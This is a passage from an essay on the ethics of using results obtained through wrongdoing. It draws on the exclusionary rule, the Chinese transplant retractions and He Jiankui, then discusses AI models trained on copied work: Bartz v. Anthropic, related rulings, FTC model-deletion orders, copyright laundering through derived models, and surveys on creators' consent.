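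The "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine extends the rule to evidence that police find indirectly. If an illegal search turns up a key, and the key opens a locker full of stolen watches, the court may exclude the watches as well as the key. The doctrine has three main exceptions.

Prosecutors may use evidence that was found illegally if it also has an independent source. NC Criminal Law's *The Independent Source Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* (2017) traces this exception to a 1920 case. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left. They then got a search warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that the marijuana was admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway.

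Another exception covers evidence that police would inevitably have discovered. Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, describes its source, *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a case about a ten-year-old girl who disappeared in Des Moines. Police had agreed not to question the suspect on a long drive, but a detective remarked that her parents deserved a Christian burial for her, and the suspect led him to the body. The court allowed evidence about the body because about 200 volunteers were already searching in that direction and would soon have found it.

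Courts also admit evidence when its connection to the misconduct has become weak enough. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted a confession from a man whom agents had illegally arrested, because he had gone home and returned voluntarily several days later to make it. Judges now consider how much time passed between the misconduct and the discovery of the evidence, what happened during that time, and how flagrant the misconduct was. *"Fruit of the Poisonous Tree" Doctrine*, a chapter of a legal treatise, warns that the law has been less clear since *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), in which the Court admitted evidence even though police had not waited long enough before entering a house.

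The court has narrowed the whole rule over time. According to Verdict (2015), a legal commentary site, the rule now applies only when its deterrent effect is strong enough, and the police are blameworthy enough, to justify the harm of applying it. This test is close to the inequality above but adds a condition about blame.

The exceptions suggest sensible ways to treat tainted research. The volunteer studies that confirmed some of the Dachau findings are like an independent source. The connection between a child's rubella vaccination today and an abortion in the 1960s has grown very weak.

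Inevitable discovery is a worse model for science because scientists compete to be first. Suppose an honest experiment would take three years and an abusive one six months. A researcher who chose the abusive one could claim credit for the discovery, then argue that somebody would have made it anyway. That argument is a good reason to let patients have the treatment, but it doesn't justify giving the researcher the credit.

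### What the rule did to the police

Before *Mapp*, New York police rarely applied for search warrants, because state courts accepted evidence obtained without one. A deputy police commissioner later explained, "So the feeling was, why bother?" After the decision, police applied for many more, which is fairly good evidence that the rule changed their behavior.

Other results are less clear. In a 1970 study, the law professor Dallin Oaks compared Cincinnati's arrests and seizures before and after *Mapp* and saw no effect, though he thought the data too poor to settle the matter. Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers for a 1987 study, and they told him that losing evidence in court had taught them the law and made them more careful.

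Some officers seem to have changed their stories instead. Researchers at Columbia University examined New York drug cases and found that after *Mapp*, police more often testified that suspects had dropped drugs on the ground, where an officer could pick them up without a search. Suspects' behavior is unlikely to have changed that much.

The rule's harms are disputed too. Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that California lost between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of felony arrests because of illegal searches. Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin compared states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the rule with states that already had it, and in 2003 estimated that the rule had raised robbery by about 8 percent and burglary by about 6 percent. Crime was rising in the 1960s for many reasons, so their estimates are uncertain. If the estimates are right, they suggest that the rule did make police search less, and that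 crime rose as a result.

Courts are better placed to deter misconduct by excluding illegally obtained evidence than editors are by refusing unethical research. Police work with prosecutors who want convictions, and a judge can exclude evidence in case after case until the department changes its practices. A researcher may have a paper refused on ethical grounds only once in a career, and can send it to another journal the next day.

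### The Chinese transplant papers

Journals tried harder to refuse research in the case of organ transplants in China. Chinese officials had acknowledged that hospitals took most of their organs from executed prisoners, who could not freely consent. In a 2019 review in BMJ Open, the Australian ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues examined 445 papers, published between 2000 and 2017, on 85,477 transplants in China. Of these papers, 99 percent did not report that donors had consented, and 92.5 percent did not state whether the organs came from executed prisoners. Yet 73 percent reported approval from an ethics committee.

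Rogers and colleagues asked journals to retract the papers until someone had investigated. By that August, PLOS ONE and Transplantation had retracted 15 between them. In 2017, Liver International had already retracted a paper on 564 liver transplants and banned two of its authors for life. In 2022, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation stopped accepting journal or meeting submissions that involved organs from donors in China.

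The case for retraction was strong. Surgeons in other countries perform the same operations with consent, so readers could usually get similar information elsewhere. The authors were still working, wanted international recognition and belonged to a system that might kill more people. Since readers would lose little, even a small chance of changing that system would justify refusal.

It is hard to show that foreign pressure changed how China obtains organs. China started a pilot programme for voluntary donors in 2010 and promised to stop using prisoners' organs from 2015, so the retractions of 2019 cannot have caused either step. Earlier pressure may have helped. The Transplantation Society, an international body, restricted Chinese participation in 2006, and Arthur Caplan and several colleagues called for a boycott in The Lancet in 2011. But some Chinese officials also wanted reform, and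 nobody can say how much the foreign pressure contributed.

It is also uncertain whether the promise was kept. In 2019 Matthew Robertson, Raymond Hinde and Jacob Lavee showed that China's official figures for voluntary donors followed a simple quadratic curve almost exactly, and concluded that someone had probably made them up. In 19 of the transplant papers, authors denied using prisoners' organs but described transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer programme. Like the New York police, these authors may have changed their wording but not their practice.

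A ban on all Chinese transplant research avoids the problem of false statements, but it gives hospitals no reward for using only willing donors, because it rejects their work along with that of hospitals that use prisoners. A better rule would accept work from any hospital that let outsiders check its donor records, if the authorities allowed such checks.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create twin girls with edited genes. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA, on their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The girls therefore faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

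He Jiankui submitted a paper to at least two leading journals, Nature and JAMA, and neither published it. He obviously wanted the recognition, so he was the kind of researcher Beecher hoped to deter. But he apparently expected a journal to accept the paper, so the refusals could not have deterred him and could only discourage later researchers. He also became famous without a journal, by announcing the births in YouTube videos.

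In December 2019, MIT Technology Review published excerpts from He Jiankui's paper with comments from other scientists. The scientists pointed out that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, although he wrote as if he had. They also saw signs that the editing might have differed from cell to cell. This supports Katz's argument for openness, because the excerpts let anyone tempted to copy the experiment see how badly it had gone, and they did so without giving him the scientific credit he wanted.

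That same month, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly reported another such birth, apart from a third child from He Jiankui's own project. That is encouraging, but the journals' refusals came together with worldwide condemnation, a prison sentence and new laws, which makes their effects impossible to separate. The best clue to the effect of the refusals is the case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who told Nature in June 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. The journals' treatment of He Jiankui had not deterred him. Rebrikov said he would seek official approval, and Russia's health ministry then called such work premature.

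### Refusing the result or punishing the wrongdoer

Prison has an advantage over refusing the benefit, because it hurts the wrongdoer without taking anything from patients. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two union negotiators, and a radio host who had no part in the recording played it on air. The court protected the broadcast, saying that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is "to impose an appropriate punishment on the person who engages in it." As Verdict notes, American law treats the press very differently from the police when they use illegally obtained information.

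Part of the reason is that when a court excludes evidence, the police lose something they broke the law to get. A patient who goes without a treatment had no part in the wrongdoing, and the researcher who did may not hear about it. Freedman reports the same objection to refusing unethically obtained data, that sick people bear the brunt of a penalty meant for investigators.

Editors have often refused a paper without punishing its author. In the survey by Angelski and colleagues, 30 of the 34 editors said that fraudulent data would probably lead them to notify an author's institution or funder, but only 17 said so about a lack of consent. In the previous five years, 29 had never told a funder about ethically uncertain research. An author whose paper is only rejected loses a few weeks, but could lose a job if the editor also writes to the hospital and the funder.

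Punishment works only if someone with power over the wrongdoer is willing to use it, and the Chinese state was unlikely to prosecute surgeons for using organs that it had supplied. Foreign journals could not put anyone on trial, so refusing to publish the research was one of the few things they could do. Refusal makes most sense in cases like this, where the wrong continues, the researchers want something outsiders can withhold, and patients can manage without the result.

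Where patients do need the result, institutions can often take away the wrongdoer's gain without losing the benefit. Courts can stop a company enforcing a patent, as they did with Merck, and American regulators have made some companies delete AI models built on improperly collected data, though that also takes the model away from its users. A journal could ask independent scientists to check and publish the useful findings from an abusive study, with a full account of the abuse and no authorship for the people responsible. Krugman would then have had less to gain from infecting children, and doctors could still have learned what he found. But this would not deter a government that wanted the results for its army and never intended to publish them.

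## When the wrong is still going on: AI models trained on copied work

Companies train chatbots and image generators on enormous collections of text and pictures, most of which they copied without asking the people who made them. They keep training new models, so if the copying is wrong, the wrong is still going on. A novelist who thinks AI companies are misusing books can cancel a chatbot subscription today, whereas a journal can't influence an army that never planned to publish.

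Because the copying is still going on, a subscription may help pay for more of it, just as the price of Colb's soap helps pay for more animal tests. Refusing to subscribe might reduce the copying, whereas nothing John Hayward did could have helped the prisoners at Dachau. Most of the writers and artists are also alive, so people can ask them what they want.

People disagree, though, about whether training a model on someone's work wrongs that person at all.

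### An open model on a laptop

Cory Doctorow thinks wrongdoing in a technology's origin usually shouldn't count against using it, and he has compared refusing AI over its origins to refusing silicon chips. He checks his writing for typos with an open model, which anyone can download and run. He writes on his blog, Pluralistic, that it catches three or four mistakes a day and that about half of its suggestions are wrong.

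In July 2026, he replied in Pluralistic's *Discernment* to strangers who kept telling him that using the model was immoral. He writes that running it uses no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor and sends nothing to an AI company. He also argues that if copying published works to count their elements and the relationships between them were wrong, search engines and the Oxford English Dictionary would be wrong too. He objects to how AI companies treat creative workers, but doubts that licensing deals would help, because the money would go to the heads of media companies.

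These replies work better against some complaints than others. The table separates complaints about a model's origin from complaints about the effects of using it now.

| Complaint | Origin or present harm | Free model on a laptop | Paid chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copied work without asking | Origin | Applies | Applies, and fees may fund more copying |
| The developer exploited the workers who labelled its data | Origin | Applies | Applies, and fees may fund more of it |
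| Data centres use electricity and water | Mostly present | Hardly applies after training | Applies |
| The output replaces paid writers and artists | Present | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Use makes AI companies more powerful | Present | Applies slightly, if at all | Applies |

Doctorow's typo-checker does almost none of the present harm. It took over from readers who had been sending him corrections for free. The complaints about origin remain, but one more person running a finished model causes no further copying. Downloads may still help the developer a little, since companies release free models partly to attract users.

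The dictionary is a good comparison for his use but not for some others, because nobody reads the Oxford English Dictionary instead of the novels it quotes. But a magazine that stops hiring an illustrator because a model can imitate her pictures harms her just as much whether the model runs in a data centre or on the editor's laptop.

### Reclaiming the models

Hong Minhee, a free-software developer, agrees with Doctorow's critics that Doctorow misdescribed them. In *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* (2026), Hong points out that Doctorow had refused on principle to open an account on the social network Bluesky, yet he calls it purism when other people refuse AI on principle.

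But Hong doesn't want people to reject the models. Karl Marx wrote that the workers who smashed looms needed time to learn the difference between the machines and the way capital used them. Hong thinks critics of AI should likewise ask who owns the models, whose labour maintains them and where the profits go. People could reclaim the models through new licences, regulation that makes companies release them, or publicly built alternatives.

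Hong also has a personal reason. Hong's first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation couldn't convey the reasoning in an essay by the critic tante, who rejects these models. The essay's website appeared to feed garbage to AI companies' scrapers, so Hong copied the text by hand and gave it to a language model. Measures that protect a writer's work from scrapers can also shut out readers who aren't fluent in English.

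Reclaiming a model would change who profits from it, but the people whose work it was trained on still wouldn't have given permission. Some critics think large models depend on taking work without consent, because they need more text than any company could ask permission to use. According to Hong, tante also argues that building a rival to the leading models would cost billions of dollars and do the same environmental damage.

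A language model can be made without unlicensed work. In 2025, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI trained one called Comma on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's early models of the same size. But the leading models were already far better, so the critics may be right about those. Even Comma doesn't fully meet the demand for consent, since many people who put an open licence on their work years ago weren't thinking about AI.

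### Denying the industry power

William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, considers most arguments against using these models weak. In Bowman (2026), *Against Vibes Part 2*, he starts from the principle that people must not cause harm, and he denies that a benefit can outweigh a harm. He rejects the arguments based on electricity use, copyright, poor-quality output and lost jobs. In his view, each describes something that isn't necessarily harmful, or blames the user for what companies and managers do.

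Bowman accepts only the argument that the AI industry is taking power from workers and using it to do harm, so people have a duty not to give it more. He thinks that praising its products uncritically or helping to spread them through a workplace breaks this duty, but that merely using a model probably doesn't, because the industry depends on investment and debt, and most subscriptions seem to lose money. He has spent about $10 on the technology, uses some professional models that his university gives him for free, and has no qualms about models that run on his own machine.

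The claim about money is doubtful. Investors accept losses because they expect customers to pay more later, and a growing number of users gives them reason to. Bowman concedes something close to this in a note he added after readers responded, where he calls it "pretty compelling" that usage data may attract investment. The concession matters because he holds that any harm, however small, makes an action unethical. If his use helps the industry raise money, it is unethical by his own principle.

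Someone who does weigh harms against benefits can be more relaxed. Canceling one $20-a-month subscription takes away $240 a year, which a large AI company won't notice. A university that cancels 50,000 subscriptions takes away $12 million a year and may get a meeting about how the company obtains its data. Bowman's work on his university's AI policy therefore probably matters more than his private boycott.

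He also dismisses the copyright argument too quickly. He writes that only reproducing copyrighted material is a violation, not downloading it. But a download makes a copy, and by the time he wrote this, one company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

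American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and any harm to the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025), and that buying a copy later did not excuse the earlier piracy (Mukherjee and Chang, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, 2026).

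Anthropic settled before a trial on damages, and another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement in July 2026. AP (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026), but it keeps its models.

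TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that some authors objected that the payment was too small, but the judge disagreed. For most infringement, American law lets a court award at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement is about four times the usual minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum.

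Anthropic pirated the books to save money and time, but Claude didn't depend on the piracy. If second-hand copies had cost $10 each, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for under $5 million. Their authors would still have received nothing, because second-hand sales pay no royalties. So the ruling settles the complaint that Anthropic stole books, but not the complaint that it used them without consent. An author who never wanted a machine to learn from her novel would still object if the company had bought the copy it scanned.

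### Later rulings

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, ruled for Meta in a similar case brought by thirteen authors. He too thought the use was highly transformative, so the authors needed strong evidence that it had damaged the market for their books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that they had none. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria judged the downloading largely by its purpose, while Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate wrong. The two judges disagreed about how much a bad source matters when the eventual use is acceptable.

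That disagreement is now part of a large case against OpenAI in New York. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Under that approach, the origin would count against a company but would not settle the case by itself.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training paid more attention to competition. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to build a rival service. On 29 September 2026, the court held that this was not fair use. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) counts 2,243 summaries that the court found original enough for copyright to protect.

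Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Ross's system found passages in court opinions and didn't write new text. Still, a company has some reason to worry if its chatbot answers questions that people used to pay a publisher to answer.

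European courts have disagreed about whether a finished model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a London judge ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. Some of the copying continues for as long as the model exists if the Munich court is right, but it ended with the training if the London judge is.

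### Orders to delete a model

A company that pays damages can keep a model it built wrongfully. American regulators have sometimes demanded disgorgement, which requires the company to give up the model itself.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The next year, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms based on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly identified shoppers as thieves, had to delete its customers' images and any models developed from them.

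The model is deleted along with the data because training passes much of the data's value on to it. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept selling the technology it had trained on them. Deletion also deters better than a small fine, which a company can treat as a business expense.

Regulators have to be able to enforce the order, though. Clearview AI built a face recognition system from billions of photographs it collected from social media and other websites without telling the people in them (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*). In 2022 France fined the American company 20 million euros and ordered it to delete its data on people in France. The next year France fined it again for not showing that it had obeyed.

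Getty Images, the publisher Ziff Davis and The New York Times have also asked American courts to order the destruction of much larger models trained on their work, according to Mukherjee and Chang. The case for deletion is weaker here. Few people missed Everalbum's face recognition, but hundreds of millions use OpenAI's models, and most of those users did nothing wrong. Payment seems better when the victims mainly lost money and the public would lose a lot from deletion. Deletion makes more sense when the model itself keeps doing the harm, as with a system that lets strangers identify anyone from a photograph.

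### Models trained on other models

A company can also avoid copying books by training its model on another model's output. Suppose Company A trains a model on pirated novels. Company B uses A's model to generate a million short stories, removes any that resemble a published book and trains a new model on the rest. A novelist suing B for infringement would normally have to show that B had access to her book and produced something substantially similar. She probably can't, even if B's model writes well partly because A's model was trained on her book.

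Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering. Their remedy, published in January 2026, borrows from the rule that can keep evidence out of court if it comes from an illegal search:

1. A court must first have ruled that the training of the original model infringed copyright.
2. The novelist must then offer evidence that the later model is "principally derived" from the original. Its developer might have started from the original's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, or relied heavily on its output.
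3. The court would presume that the later model is tainted, and the developer would have to show that it isn't.
4. If the developer fails, the novelist can get a remedy without pointing to any similar passage.

The developer could rebut the presumption by proving a clean lineage with licences and tamper-evident records of all the training data. It could also prove that it had removed what the model got from the original, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by making the model unlearn it. Filtering out suspicious passages would not be enough, and independent auditors would have to test any claim of unlearning.

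This puts the burden of proof on B, because only B knows what went into its model. American patent law shifts the burden in a similar way when a manufacturer's process is secret.

The remedies are fairly restrained. A court could order the developer to pay royalties or disable the part of a model derived from the copied work, and would order the whole model destroyed only in exceptional cases. It could also ban a model for as long as lawful development would have taken. Such a ban fits the idea that a wrong contributes only the time it saves. If using A's output brought B's model out eight months early, an eight-month ban would remove that advantage, and the public could then use the model.

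The law professor Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict intellectual property rule of this kind could penalize valuable products that don't infringe anyone's rights. He preferred to consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily owners could detect the infringement, and how much the final product added. Mukherjee and Chang reply that nobody can judge these things reliably after several generations of models. They also expect their rule to push companies towards lawful data, just as licensed music streaming followed the closure of the file-sharing service Napster.

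A start-up that built on a popular free model in good faith would still struggle to defend itself, because it has no records of how someone else trained that model. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts reduce the damages for innocent infringers, but it also costs money to prove innocence.

The rule might also rarely apply. Anthropic's settlement ended its case without a final judgment, and Alsup had held that the training itself was fair use. A developer that expects to lose can pay the authors before a judgment so that the presumption doesn't apply to its later models. Ross lost in court, but Brinsa notes that it shut down its service in 2021, so there may be no later models to sue over.

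### Asking the people whose work it was

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI. They report that 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of the practitioners opposed training AI models on people's work without consent, while 4 percent of the public and 31 percent of the practitioners supported it.

Loakman and Lin present this as opposition to training on copyrighted work, but their question didn't mention copyright. They asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data," such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without "explicit informed consent." Someone could answer no only because of concerns about privacy. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers found people through university email lists, social media and a website where users answer one another's surveys,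 and most of those who replied in 2025 were European.

More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots. Since 90 percent opposed training without consent, at least 40 percent must have both opposed it and used chatbots. They may be inconsistent, or they may think, as many people do about Sims's operation, that a practice can be wrong without making it wrong to use the result. But unlike using Sims's operation, using a chatbot may help pay for more of the practice they oppose.

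For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers. All wanted payment if a company trained a model on their work, though many employees thought their salary covered this while they held the job. Almost all wanted the company to ask first. Several cared much more about personal projects than about work for an employer. One designer didn't mind a model being trained on his work designs but would be "mad" if it were trained on his personal ones.

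They disagreed most about credit. Some wanted it, but others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, or that it belonged to their employer. A few objected to being credited because they couldn't control what the model would make. The same designer feared that a far-right group might create images with a model trained on his work. Albert Schatz, by contrast, knew what streptomycin did when he fought for years to have his name attached to it.

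The researchers interviewed twenty people, many of whom they found through their own contacts or a freelancing website, so the sample can't represent creative workers in general. But the interviews show that a package of consent, credit and payment would include something some people don't want.

They don't show how much anyone should get. Suppose a training set contains 10 trillion words and a novel contains 100,000, or one part in 100 million. If the model earned $10 billion in profit, the novel's share by length would be $100. Length is a poor measure, because a good novel may improve a model far more than the same number of words from web pages. But payment for training alone could easily be much less than the $3,000 per book Anthropic is paying for piracy.

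Asking isn't always enough to get real consent. A programmer told Kyi and colleagues that employees can't really refuse when their company wants to train on their code. Another was comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. Pistilli and Trevelin add that people can't foresee everything a model might do with their data. An actor who agrees to record audiobooks may later hear a copy of his voice giving financial advice. He also can't fully withdraw his consent, because removing the influence of his recordings from a finished model usually means retraining it.

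But companies regularly train new models, and they could ask permission again each time. A licence that covered one model at a time would let the programmer agree this year and refuse next year, after seeing what the tools could do. It would also let the actor keep his recordings out of the next model, though not out of copies of the old one that people had already downloaded.
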